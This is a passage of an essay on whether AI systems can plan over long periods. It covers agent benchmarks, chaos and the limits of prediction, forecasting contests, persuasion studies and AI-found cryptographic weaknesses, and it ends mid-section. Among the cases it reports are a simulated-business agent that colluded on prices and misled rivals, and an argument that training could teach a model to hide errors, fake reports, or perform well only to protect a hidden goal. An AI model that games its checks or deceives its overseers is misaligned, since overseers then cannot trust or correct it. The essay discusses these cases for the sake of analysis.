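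Part of that gap comes from the conversion. The longest horizon METR itself measured for a public model was 27 hours at a 50% success rate, and that model's horizon at 80% must be shorter. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, still very large. The internal figures may also include requests that nobody could fulfill. If more than one in five requests were impossible at every task length, no model could reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies.

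Models also fell short at Epoch AI, a research organization that tried six of them on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even these two models, which lead its index of general capability.

Progress on whole projects has still been fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, such as designing a product or animating a video. People judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The median project took a professional about 11 hours. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6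 Astra.

This is good evidence that time horizons are also growing outside automatically scored software tasks. It also fits with Hong's result, because a freelancer receives a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee has to know a lot that nobody has written down. METR likewise compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire could do in two hours, rather than what someone who already knows the project could do. Neither the index nor METR's tasks measure how well an agent can decide which projects are worth doing.

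### Learning how an unfamiliar world works

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested world models more directly. Their method, WorldTest, first lets a person or an AI model explore an environment with no goal or reward. It then sets a problem that requires an understanding of how the environment works. They built 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and sandcastles, and set three problems in each:

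- predict the hidden part of a scene
- notice when one of the world's rules changes
- reach a target arrangement through a series of actions

The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people did better than the models in every environment and on all three types of problem.

People also explored differently from the AI models. About an eighth of the distinct actions people tried were resets, which returned the world to its starting state, and another eighth were pauses to see what would happen if they did nothing. Resets and pauses together made up less than 7% of the distinct actions each model tried. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter would to check whether a result was reliable. The models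 often kept to the rules they had inferred even after noticing evidence against them.

The scoring favors people because the "human" score is the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts at each problem, while each AI model had a single try. Warrier and colleagues chose this score because many online participants make little effort, but it represents a fairly good performance rather than a typical one. People also saw moving pictures, while the models read grids as lists of color names.

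The models date from 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The result is more useful as evidence that an agent can be good at long tasks without being as good at learning a new world. An agent that has read millions of programs starts a software task with a good model of how software behaves, but in one of these grid worlds it has to work out the rules by experiment. More computation did not always help, as scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in only 25 of the 43 worlds.

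### Agents with a perfect simulator

An agent with a poor world model might do better if it could use a good one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with nine models that take both images and text. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, find their way through rooms, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Before acting, they could try a move in an exact copy of the environment and see what happened.

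| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved slightly. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered average performance on every task. Agents often got stuck in loops or replanned repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm the move they already favored rather than to compare several.

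I. J. Good showed that free information cannot make a lone decision maker's best choice worse, so the loss must come from how the agents used the simulator or from what they gave up to use it. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated move uses one of a limited number of turns, just as a real move does, so an agent that simulated a lot could run out. The researchers also found that agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less, but harder puzzles may have caused both the extra calls and the failures.

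GPT-5 gained most where a mistake is hard to undo. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. It was the strongest model in the study, which did not test Claude or Gemini. Better models may have learned to use such tools since then. Even so, GPT-5 could write working software but solved very few Sokoban puzzles with a perfect simulator, while the much smaller network that Bush and colleagues studied had learned through practice to plan ahead in that game.

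### Running a simulated business

Running a simulated business is a longer test. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model broke down in some runs. In one, an agent wrongly decided that its business had closed, then reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them.

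A harder version, released in November 2025, covers a simulated year in which some suppliers overcharge or go out of business. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best early result, about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed coherent for the full simulated year and reached about $8,000. That is about an eighth of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

Even running a shop successfully for a year requires little long-range planning. A shopkeeper who looks a week or two ahead, reorders what sells and keeps some cash in hand can continue indefinitely. The test measures whether an agent can go hundreds of days without a ruinous mistake, which is a valuable ability but depends more on reliability than on foresight.

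In a version with several rival machines, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded three other agents to fix prices, directed rivals to expensive suppliers, and kept its own cheap ones secret. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Price-fixing is an old human strategy that regulators would recognize, so there was neither a finding gap nor a following gap. But the fixed prices do show an agent anticipating how others would respond and giving up the immediate gain from undercutting them.

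### How much time the weakness leaves

Ten years ago it seemed plausible that any AI system with human-like skills would also be good at planning over long periods. AI safety researchers now disagree about how reassuring it is that the skills came first. Some think people have been lucky, because if the two abilities always came together, today's systems might already be planning against them. Others reply that a delay helps only if people use it well, and people are poor strategists themselves. They could lose control of the future even if no better planner takes it from them, for example by releasing a dangerous engineered organism or by relying on AI systems that are persuasive but reason badly about values. The more hopeful researchers answer that people plan badly partly because they spend so little time on it.

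The figures only partly support the claim of luck. Agents did poorly at judging research ideas, learning new worlds and using a simulator. But a system that completes 41.3% of freelance projects can clearly pursue a goal through many stages, and a few years ago it would have seemed a capable long-range agent. It may lack good judgment about distant goals more than the ability to keep working toward them.

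The delay may also be short. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, by the autumn of 2028. If the doubling time returns to seven months, they will get there in the middle of 2030. If today's figure is off by a factor of 2.3, the first date would move by only about four months. These dates are for checkable tasks, and strategic planning could improve earlier or later than that.

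The reply about human weakness is harder to test, because few of these experiments measure people over long periods either. METR's finding that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments supports the worry about AI systems that reason badly about values. For long-range strategy, there are hardly any human scores to compare with the models' scores, and one person's attempt at running a simulated vending machine is a weak baseline.

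### Plans that last for years

No benchmark yet measures how well an agent carries out a plan that takes years and that other people are trying to stop, partly because building one would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million. If each task took a working year, the same design would require 200,000 hours and, at the same rate, more than $60 million. It would also take at least a year, and on the current trend, models' time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time.

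Simulations such as Vending-Bench can compress the time a long task takes, but their designers have to decide in advance what can happen. Real opponents form alliances, change the law or notice things the designers didn't think of. An agent that does well in a simulated market may have learned the habits of its simulated rivals, much as KataGo's play had a weakness that its usual opponents never exposed.

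A real trial would avoid that problem but produce very little data. If an AI agent ran a company against human competitors for three years, the trial would yield one result, and luck would account for much of it. If a better planner won 60% of such contests, researchers would need close to 200 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage at the usual standard of statistical significance.

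## How far ahead anyone can usefully predict

Even with more money, a longer trial would also run into the limits of prediction. Many events become unpredictable beyond some point, and a planner gains nothing by looking past it. In 2022 Barak and Edelman used this limit to argue that AI will gain the least over people in long-term strategy.

### The argument for a ceiling on strategy

Barak and Edelman sort work by how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before construction, and a programmer can run new software within minutes. But nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with much confidence until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at many short-term tasks. They assume for the sake of argument that someone will build AI systems that plan over years, but doubt these systems would plan much better than people.

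Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, until they are no better than a simple rule. A large weather simulation easily beats the rule "expect the average for this date" when the date is tomorrow. When the date is three months away, the simulation has almost no advantage, and a larger one would not help. They think the fortunes of companies and countries over many years mostly lie beyond this point, because they depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. If so, an elaborate plan full of moves and countermoves would do little better than a plain, sensible one.

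Barak and Edelman also think a long-term AI planner should be compared with people who have AI help, rather than with unaided people, as it usually is. By the time anyone builds a capable long-term planner, people will have short-term AI systems to write their software, find security flaws and give advice. Barak and Edelman therefore compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. If the engineers are equally good and extra skill at strategy adds little, the all-AI firm has no decisive advantage.

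Chess is an awkward precedent for teams of people and AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. But chess has no chance events or hidden information, so it rewards long calculation much more than a market or a war does.

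### What leaders' test scores suggest

Barak and Edelman support their argument with tests that the Swedish army gave to young men before military service. Economists later matched the scores with the men's occupations. Both scores run from 1 to 9, with an average slightly above 5.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
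| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if long-range decisions depended mainly on processing information, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of the population in that ability. But even those at the largest companies average less than one standard deviation above the mean, and doctors score higher. According to Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company*, Samuli Knüpfer of BI Norwegian Business School has similarly observed that a large company often has more than a hundred employees who outscore its chief executive on qualities that people associate with managers.

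This is weak evidence about planning. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that there are many kinds of cognitive ability, that experience also matters, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate. When a job requires several qualities, the person hired is rarely the best at any one of them. A decathlon champion seldom holds the world record in a single event, even though speed matters in the decathlon. The scores also rise with responsibility, from 5.8 for the heads of small companies to 6.7 for the heads of large ones, as one would expect if ability helped. Comparisons among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

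### How fast an error grows

The limit on prediction is easiest to calculate for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a measurement is *e* at the start and doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size *E*, which takes

T = d · log₂(E/e).

Making the measurement *k* times as accurate therefore adds *d* · log₂*k* days to the forecast. If errors double every day and a half, a tenfold improvement adds five days and a thousandfold improvement adds about 15, with another factor of a thousand needed for the next 15. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe these as logarithmic returns and argue that they limit some abilities, however intelligent the agent is.

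*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly prediction errors grow when a ball bounces among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the disks are curved, two slightly different paths leave a disk at different angles, and the gap between them grows at least fivefold by the next disk. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, and the predicted ball may hit a disk that the real one misses. With a camera accurate to a millimeter, the ball's path could be predicted for only about two bounces. A camera ten million times as accurate, able to measure to the width of an atom, would add only ten more. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better.

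Averages can often be predicted even when individual events can't. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but anyone can look up how often it rains there in April. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems lack even this regularity, because their averages also shift unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which would make it harder for an AI system to manipulate someone precisely over a long period. Other behavior is predictable far ahead, so a manipulator could rely on habits and incentives instead. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes both predictable and unpredictable processes at every scale, from molecules to societies.

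### Have AI weather models moved the limit?

Weather is the standard example of chaos, but the simple formula overestimates how far ahead it can be predicted. Errors at the scale of a thundercloud grow much faster than errors in the position of a large storm system, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as many as the one before, no number of improvements would add more than ten days in total. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and for decades they have put the limit on forecasting the weather on individual days at about two weeks.

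The exact figure has always been somewhat uncertain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study of an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent work reviewed in the paper suggests that reducing errors in the starting data tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. This agrees with the formula, since today's forecasts are useful for about ten days. In other simulations, the limit is 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

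AI weather models learn how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next by training on about 40 years of past weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) notes that these models have beaten the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast. So far, these gains fall within the accepted limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

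Vonich and Hakim tested whether weather forecasts can have skill beyond the usual two-week limit. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to reduce the error between its forecast and the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the average error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and the error fell by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, tuned over 32 days with more precise arithmetic, GraphCast remained useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

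No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. The tuning also partly compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They conclude that a forecast can stay good for a month from some starting conditions, but leave open whether anyone can find those conditions in advance.

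In most AI weather models, tiny errors grow at a steady rate and never show the explosive early growth of the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this is likely because the training data leave out the smallest and fastest processes. They tested this on a toy model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced moments, predicted them well. An identical network trained on all the variables at every moment reproduced the explosive growth, but its errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large. The network with less data had apparently learned the average effect of the fast variables without following each one.

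Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time does so for only 2.0. Part of that difference may arise simply because the hourly version feeds its own output back in 24 times as often, which gives errors more chances to build up. Still, the toy atmosphere is a good example of an agent that predicts worse because it observes more. I. J. Good's theorem about free information still holds, because the network could in principle have ignored the extra detail, but training did not teach it to.

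Leaving out small scales can also make forecasts seem more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues tested four AI models that each produce 50 forecasts from one start, so that the spread among them indicates how uncertain the weather is. In one, NeuralGCM, the forecasts began too close together at scales of about 400 km and did not spread apart as they should have, so they understated the uncertainty in regional weather. The researchers tested only one starting date, in June 2021, so the size of the problem may vary.

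### Correcting course instead of predicting

Good pinball players score well in spite of the chaos. Heninger says that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where nobody can predict it. In a LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, critics replied that this undermines the argument, because a limit on predicting the ball does not limit the score. They said the best players can keep going until they are exhausted.

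One commenter argued that fast reactions, accurate predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for one another. Suppose a machine could measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimeter and nudge it back on course after every bounce. The error would only reach half a millimeter before each correction, so the machine could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely. Without corrections, it would lose the ball after about four bounces. The commenter's real-world example is a fusion reactor, whose hot gas is extremely chaotic. Its control system is fairly simple but reacts before disturbances have time to grow.

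Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, used an economic model to study how much the ability to adjust reduces the need for long-range forecasts. In every period, a decision maker in a changing world receives new forecasts for all future periods and can adjust, but loses more from a large, sudden change than from the same change made in small steps. This assumption favors long-range forecasts, because early warning allows gradual change. Accurate short-range forecasts could still be much more valuable than accurate long-range ones, even when losses from adjusting were high and the decision maker cared a lot about the future.

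This result supports Barak and Edelman's view that the ability to predict decades ahead may be less useful than it seems. But it also means that chaos offers people little protection, since an AI that notices changes sooner and responds faster could outperform them without any long-range foresight. The AI would need some way to act on whatever it was trying to steer, and people could still restrict that.

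### Growth and small advantages

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. A chaotic system loses all trace of its starting point when it keeps moving within a fixed range, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range, so an early advantage need not disappear. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule best approximates the predictable part of such growth, and that the rest is noise no one can forecast. Kosoy replied that processes in the world run at many speeds, and that a planner can start with the slowest and work back to what has to happen sooner.

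Barak's answer works better for forecasting a trend than for changing one. An agent whose resources grow by 10% a year will have about ten times as much after 50 years as one that started with the same amount and grew by 5%. The faster agent only has to make somewhat better investments, inventions or alliances on average. Most of those decisions may be short-term, and neither agent needs to know what will happen in any particular year. Barak and Edelman could accept this and add that the resources of people with AI engineers would grow quickly too.

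Limits on prediction also matter less in a contest, where an agent only has to do better than its rivals. Suppose a conflict consists of many separate decisions, and the better side has a 53% chance of winning each one. That side would win most of the decisions in about 69% of conflicts with 100 decisions, and in about 97% of those with 1,000. Unpredictability therefore protects the weaker side best when there are few decisions or when one piece of luck affects them all.

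*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos, in its simplest form, would prove that humans can't plan either. People can plan because they have found regularities such as seasons, chemistry and compound interest. Concluding that AI systems could do little more would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities. This is a good objection to the simplest form of the argument, but Barak and Edelman make the narrower claim that little is left to discover in strategy, which needs evidence from strategy itself.

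### Can short-term helpers stay short-term?

The comparison between two firms assumes that people can have powerful AI helpers with only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman thought the difficulty of long-range training would favor such helpers. If 2% of actions lead to a dead end, a system that acts at random reaches a reward 100 steps away about 13% of the time, but one 1,000 steps away only about twice in a billion attempts. At the longer distance, it would almost never get the feedback it needs to learn. This obstacle has proved weaker than it looked in 2022, since public models can now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, though many of those tasks provide useful feedback along the way.

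Christiano argued that short-term training could still produce long-term aims. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software and scores each program by how well it seems to work in its first hour. The system might learn to raise its score by hiding errors or faking user reports. If the company discovers this months later, it can use those cases to train the system not to cheat. The system might then stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat only in ways the company will never discover, which requires caring about what happens long after the first hour. Christiano made a wild guess of a 40% chance that this would be a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

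A system might also have acquired a long-term goal by accident earlier in training. It would then have a reason to do well on its short tasks, to keep further training from changing that goal, and its scores would look the same as an honest system's.

One participant in the same exchange objected that companies would notice. A company that uses a deceptive AI system suffers much of the damage itself, as it would with a dishonest accountant, so it has a strong reason to find the cause. Another participant replied that the cheapest remedy might remove only the visible symptoms, and companies would be satisfied with it as long as it seemed to work. They disagreed largely about how often hidden cheating would cause visible losses before it became dangerous.

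Even AI helpers with no long-term aims can be hard to direct. Kosoy asked how anyone would specify the short-term goal of giving a laboratory foolproof defenses against a dangerous organism. People can check a program against a list of requirements, but they may not know what they have left off the list.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting tournaments provide a record of how people and AI systems compare. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in forecasting world events is unavoidable and that skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

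Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts of public events, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs, scoring each group as a team. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

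The score depends on the probabilities that the two sides gave to what actually happened. If these are *p* and *q*, the difference on a question is

100 · ln(p/q).

A lead of 20 points therefore means that when the bots gave the correct outcome a 50% chance, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, they gave it 50.1%.

In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won it before. The winner of a contest with many entrants is usually lucky as well as good, so a single contest is a noisy test, but taking both first and second place is harder to attribute to luck.

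The tie could mean that both sides have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that the bots are overtaking the professionals. The small change between spring and summer is slight evidence for a limit, because the bots should have gained several points at the earlier rate of 20 points a year. However, a lead of several points may be too small to detect in one season's questions. Bots that read betting odds and published forecasts would also tend to catch up with people and then slow down, because copying would not help them get ahead.

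A better test is how often the two sides disagree. Suppose two events both happen, and the professionals had given them chances of 80% and 40%, while the bots had given them 40% and 80%. The two sides tie, but a forecaster who averaged their probabilities would have given each event 60% and beaten both by about six points per question. Because the score is logarithmic, whenever two sides tie overall but disagree on some questions, averaging their probabilities scores higher than either side. If the professionals and bots both knew everything there was to know, they would give the same probabilities and averaging would gain nothing.

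Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. Even with equal accuracy, AI agents would be more useful than human experts because a company can run copies of a bot on thousands of questions at once, while ten professionals can study only a limited number each week. An agent that forecast every shipment, law and election in the world no better than an expert would still find opportunities that a few experts had no time to look for.

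### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman also doubted that intelligence helps much with persuasion, citing how hard it is to take a bone from a dog. A critic replied that people are much better at this than other dogs are, because people can distract the dog or offer it something it likes more.

In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (Hackenburg et al., *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). This is strong evidence that people are not near a limit on persuasion in general, because AI could not have nearly tripled the canvassers' results if they had already been close to that limit.

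The experiment doesn't refute the prediction itself, which is narrower. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donations as a test, because people often give to charity willingly. Getting someone to hand over a password or ignore a safety rule might be much harder, since people have more reason to be suspicious. But the experiment does weaken the reason for expecting AI to fail, which was that people are already about as good at persuasion as anyone can be.

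Persuasion may have proved easier for AI than strategy because feedback comes quickly. A fundraiser learns within minutes whether an appeal worked and can try another on the next person. This explanation fits Barak and Edelman's general claim that AI does best where people can soon judge the result, even though AI's success at persuasion counts against their doubts about it. But someone who can win over many people, one conversation at a time, may not need an elaborate strategy to gain influence.

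### Forecasts over years

Nearly all the questions in these contests resolve within months, while the dispute about strategy concerns years or decades. The best long-range records come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that 284 experts did only slightly better than chance on average and worse than simple statistical rules. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

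Some slow changes can be predicted further ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. Specialists did better than well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. A nuclear program takes many years and leaves traces that an expert can recognize, whereas borders may change suddenly when a state breaks up. So how far ahead people can usefully predict depends on the subject, and knowledge can still help well beyond five years.

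People can also miss large changes that are only a few years away. In 2022 Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters with excellent records when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. On average they gave it a 2.3% chance by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. We can't judge the forecasters from one question, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but it is hard to believe that 2.3% was the best estimate anyone could have made.

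AI systems have no comparable long-range record because the bots that now tie with professionals are too new for anyone to have scored their five-year forecasts. Researchers could get an answer sooner by training a model only on text written before 2015 and asking it to predict events in 2020 and 2025. They would have to make sure no later text slipped in, and the model would have much less to learn from than today's systems do.

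## Findings and incidents from AI systems in use

AI systems have no track record with five-year forecasts yet, but in 2026 they solved problems that people had worked on for years. The history of human attempts at an open research problem helps to show whether capable people looked for the answer and missed it. What those people do with the answer afterward shows how well they can follow it.

### An attack on HAWK

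A digital signature lets a website prove that a message came from it. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge most signatures in use today, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new schemes that would resist quantum attacks. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000.

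The signature scheme HAWK disguises a very regular lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions. An attacker who can undo the disguise can forge signatures. Mythos found a symmetry, a way of moving the lattice exactly onto itself, that shortens the attacker's search. This roughly halves HAWK's security in bits, where each bit doubles the attacker's work. For a small test version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At that ratio, if the new attack takes three hours, the old one would take about 23,000 years. Full-size HAWK is still impractical to break, but restoring its intended security would require doubling the size of its keys, which would remove its main advantage, efficiency.

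Experts had come close to the same attack. A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved in *HAWK* that such a symmetry would halve the number of security bits, but they thought it plausible that no more easy ones remained. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent now thinks that only one modest step was missing, and a person reached similar results later that week. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack needed only a more thorough use of known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics.

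People had no trouble following the attack. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reports that a cryptographer confirmed it about five hours after its publication, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 12 hours later. The designers had longer than this to respond, because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, a month before publishing it. Still, the gap between AI and people was clearly in finding the attack, and it was narrow.

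The human role in the discovery was small. The Anthropic researcher who ran the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the work. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another found a way to use it.

### Results that take longer to check than to find

Anthropic published a second attack the same day, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. The standard version scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer. Mythos sped up the best existing attack on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still has no practical use, because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

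Mythos found the method in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They were not cryptography experts, so specialists might have been much faster. This was still a temporary following gap, which would have mattered if the attack had been practical. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck for cryptography research. Green thinks it already is one, because models are even better at producing plausible results than correct ones.

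A practical attack is easier to check because anyone can run it. Mythos also found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The attack recovers a secret key within an hour on a desktop computer, so the researchers could confirm that it worked before they understood why some keys were harder to recover than others. The householder with the air conditioner's blueprint could not have used this kind of check, because they had to judge the machine before anyone switched it on.

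### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects now used to protect much of the internet's traffic. Each came with a "seed", a long number that determined part of the curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create curves it could break.

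According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), NSA employee Jerry Solinas recalled making the seeds from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He no longer remembered the exact words, and searchers tried to guess them. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty of more than $12,000 for the answer.

In October 2026, an internal version of Claude found how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated in under half an hour. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda wrote a separate program that followed the same steps and reproduced the published seeds.

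The gap here was purely in finding the answer, since anyone who knows a little programming can follow it. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so a computer can try every starting time. The searchers had the wrong model of where the seeds came from, so guessing more sentences would never have helped. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, notes that the Anthropic employee who posed the problem did not mention the joke sentence. The story may have been in Claude's training data, but a person who had never heard it might also have tried clock times sooner.

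The answer also makes a deliberate weakness very unlikely. Even if the NSA could pick any second in two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The method that critics feared would have used about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many. The generator produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good reason for the omissions.

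### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot inspect

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

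Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the US government has named the affected standards. Outsiders don't know whether the flaws break the standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, did confirm that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

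Cryptographers usually study an algorithm for many years before the internet depends on it, so capable people had almost certainly looked for such flaws. Whitehouse's confirmation suggests that some experts can follow the result, but only a small group can test how easily. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third probably can too, and withholding the methods will not keep them secret for long.

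People can defend themselves without understanding the attack, because they only need to switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Switching protects only future messages, so anyone who has stored old encrypted traffic could still read it if the weaknesses turn out to allow that.

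### Checking a proof and understanding it

If you spin a globe, the line through its poles stays in place. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation keeps some line in place, provided the coordinates can be complex numbers. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum mechanics. Must every bounded linear transformation map some closed subspace, other than the origin and the whole space, into itself?

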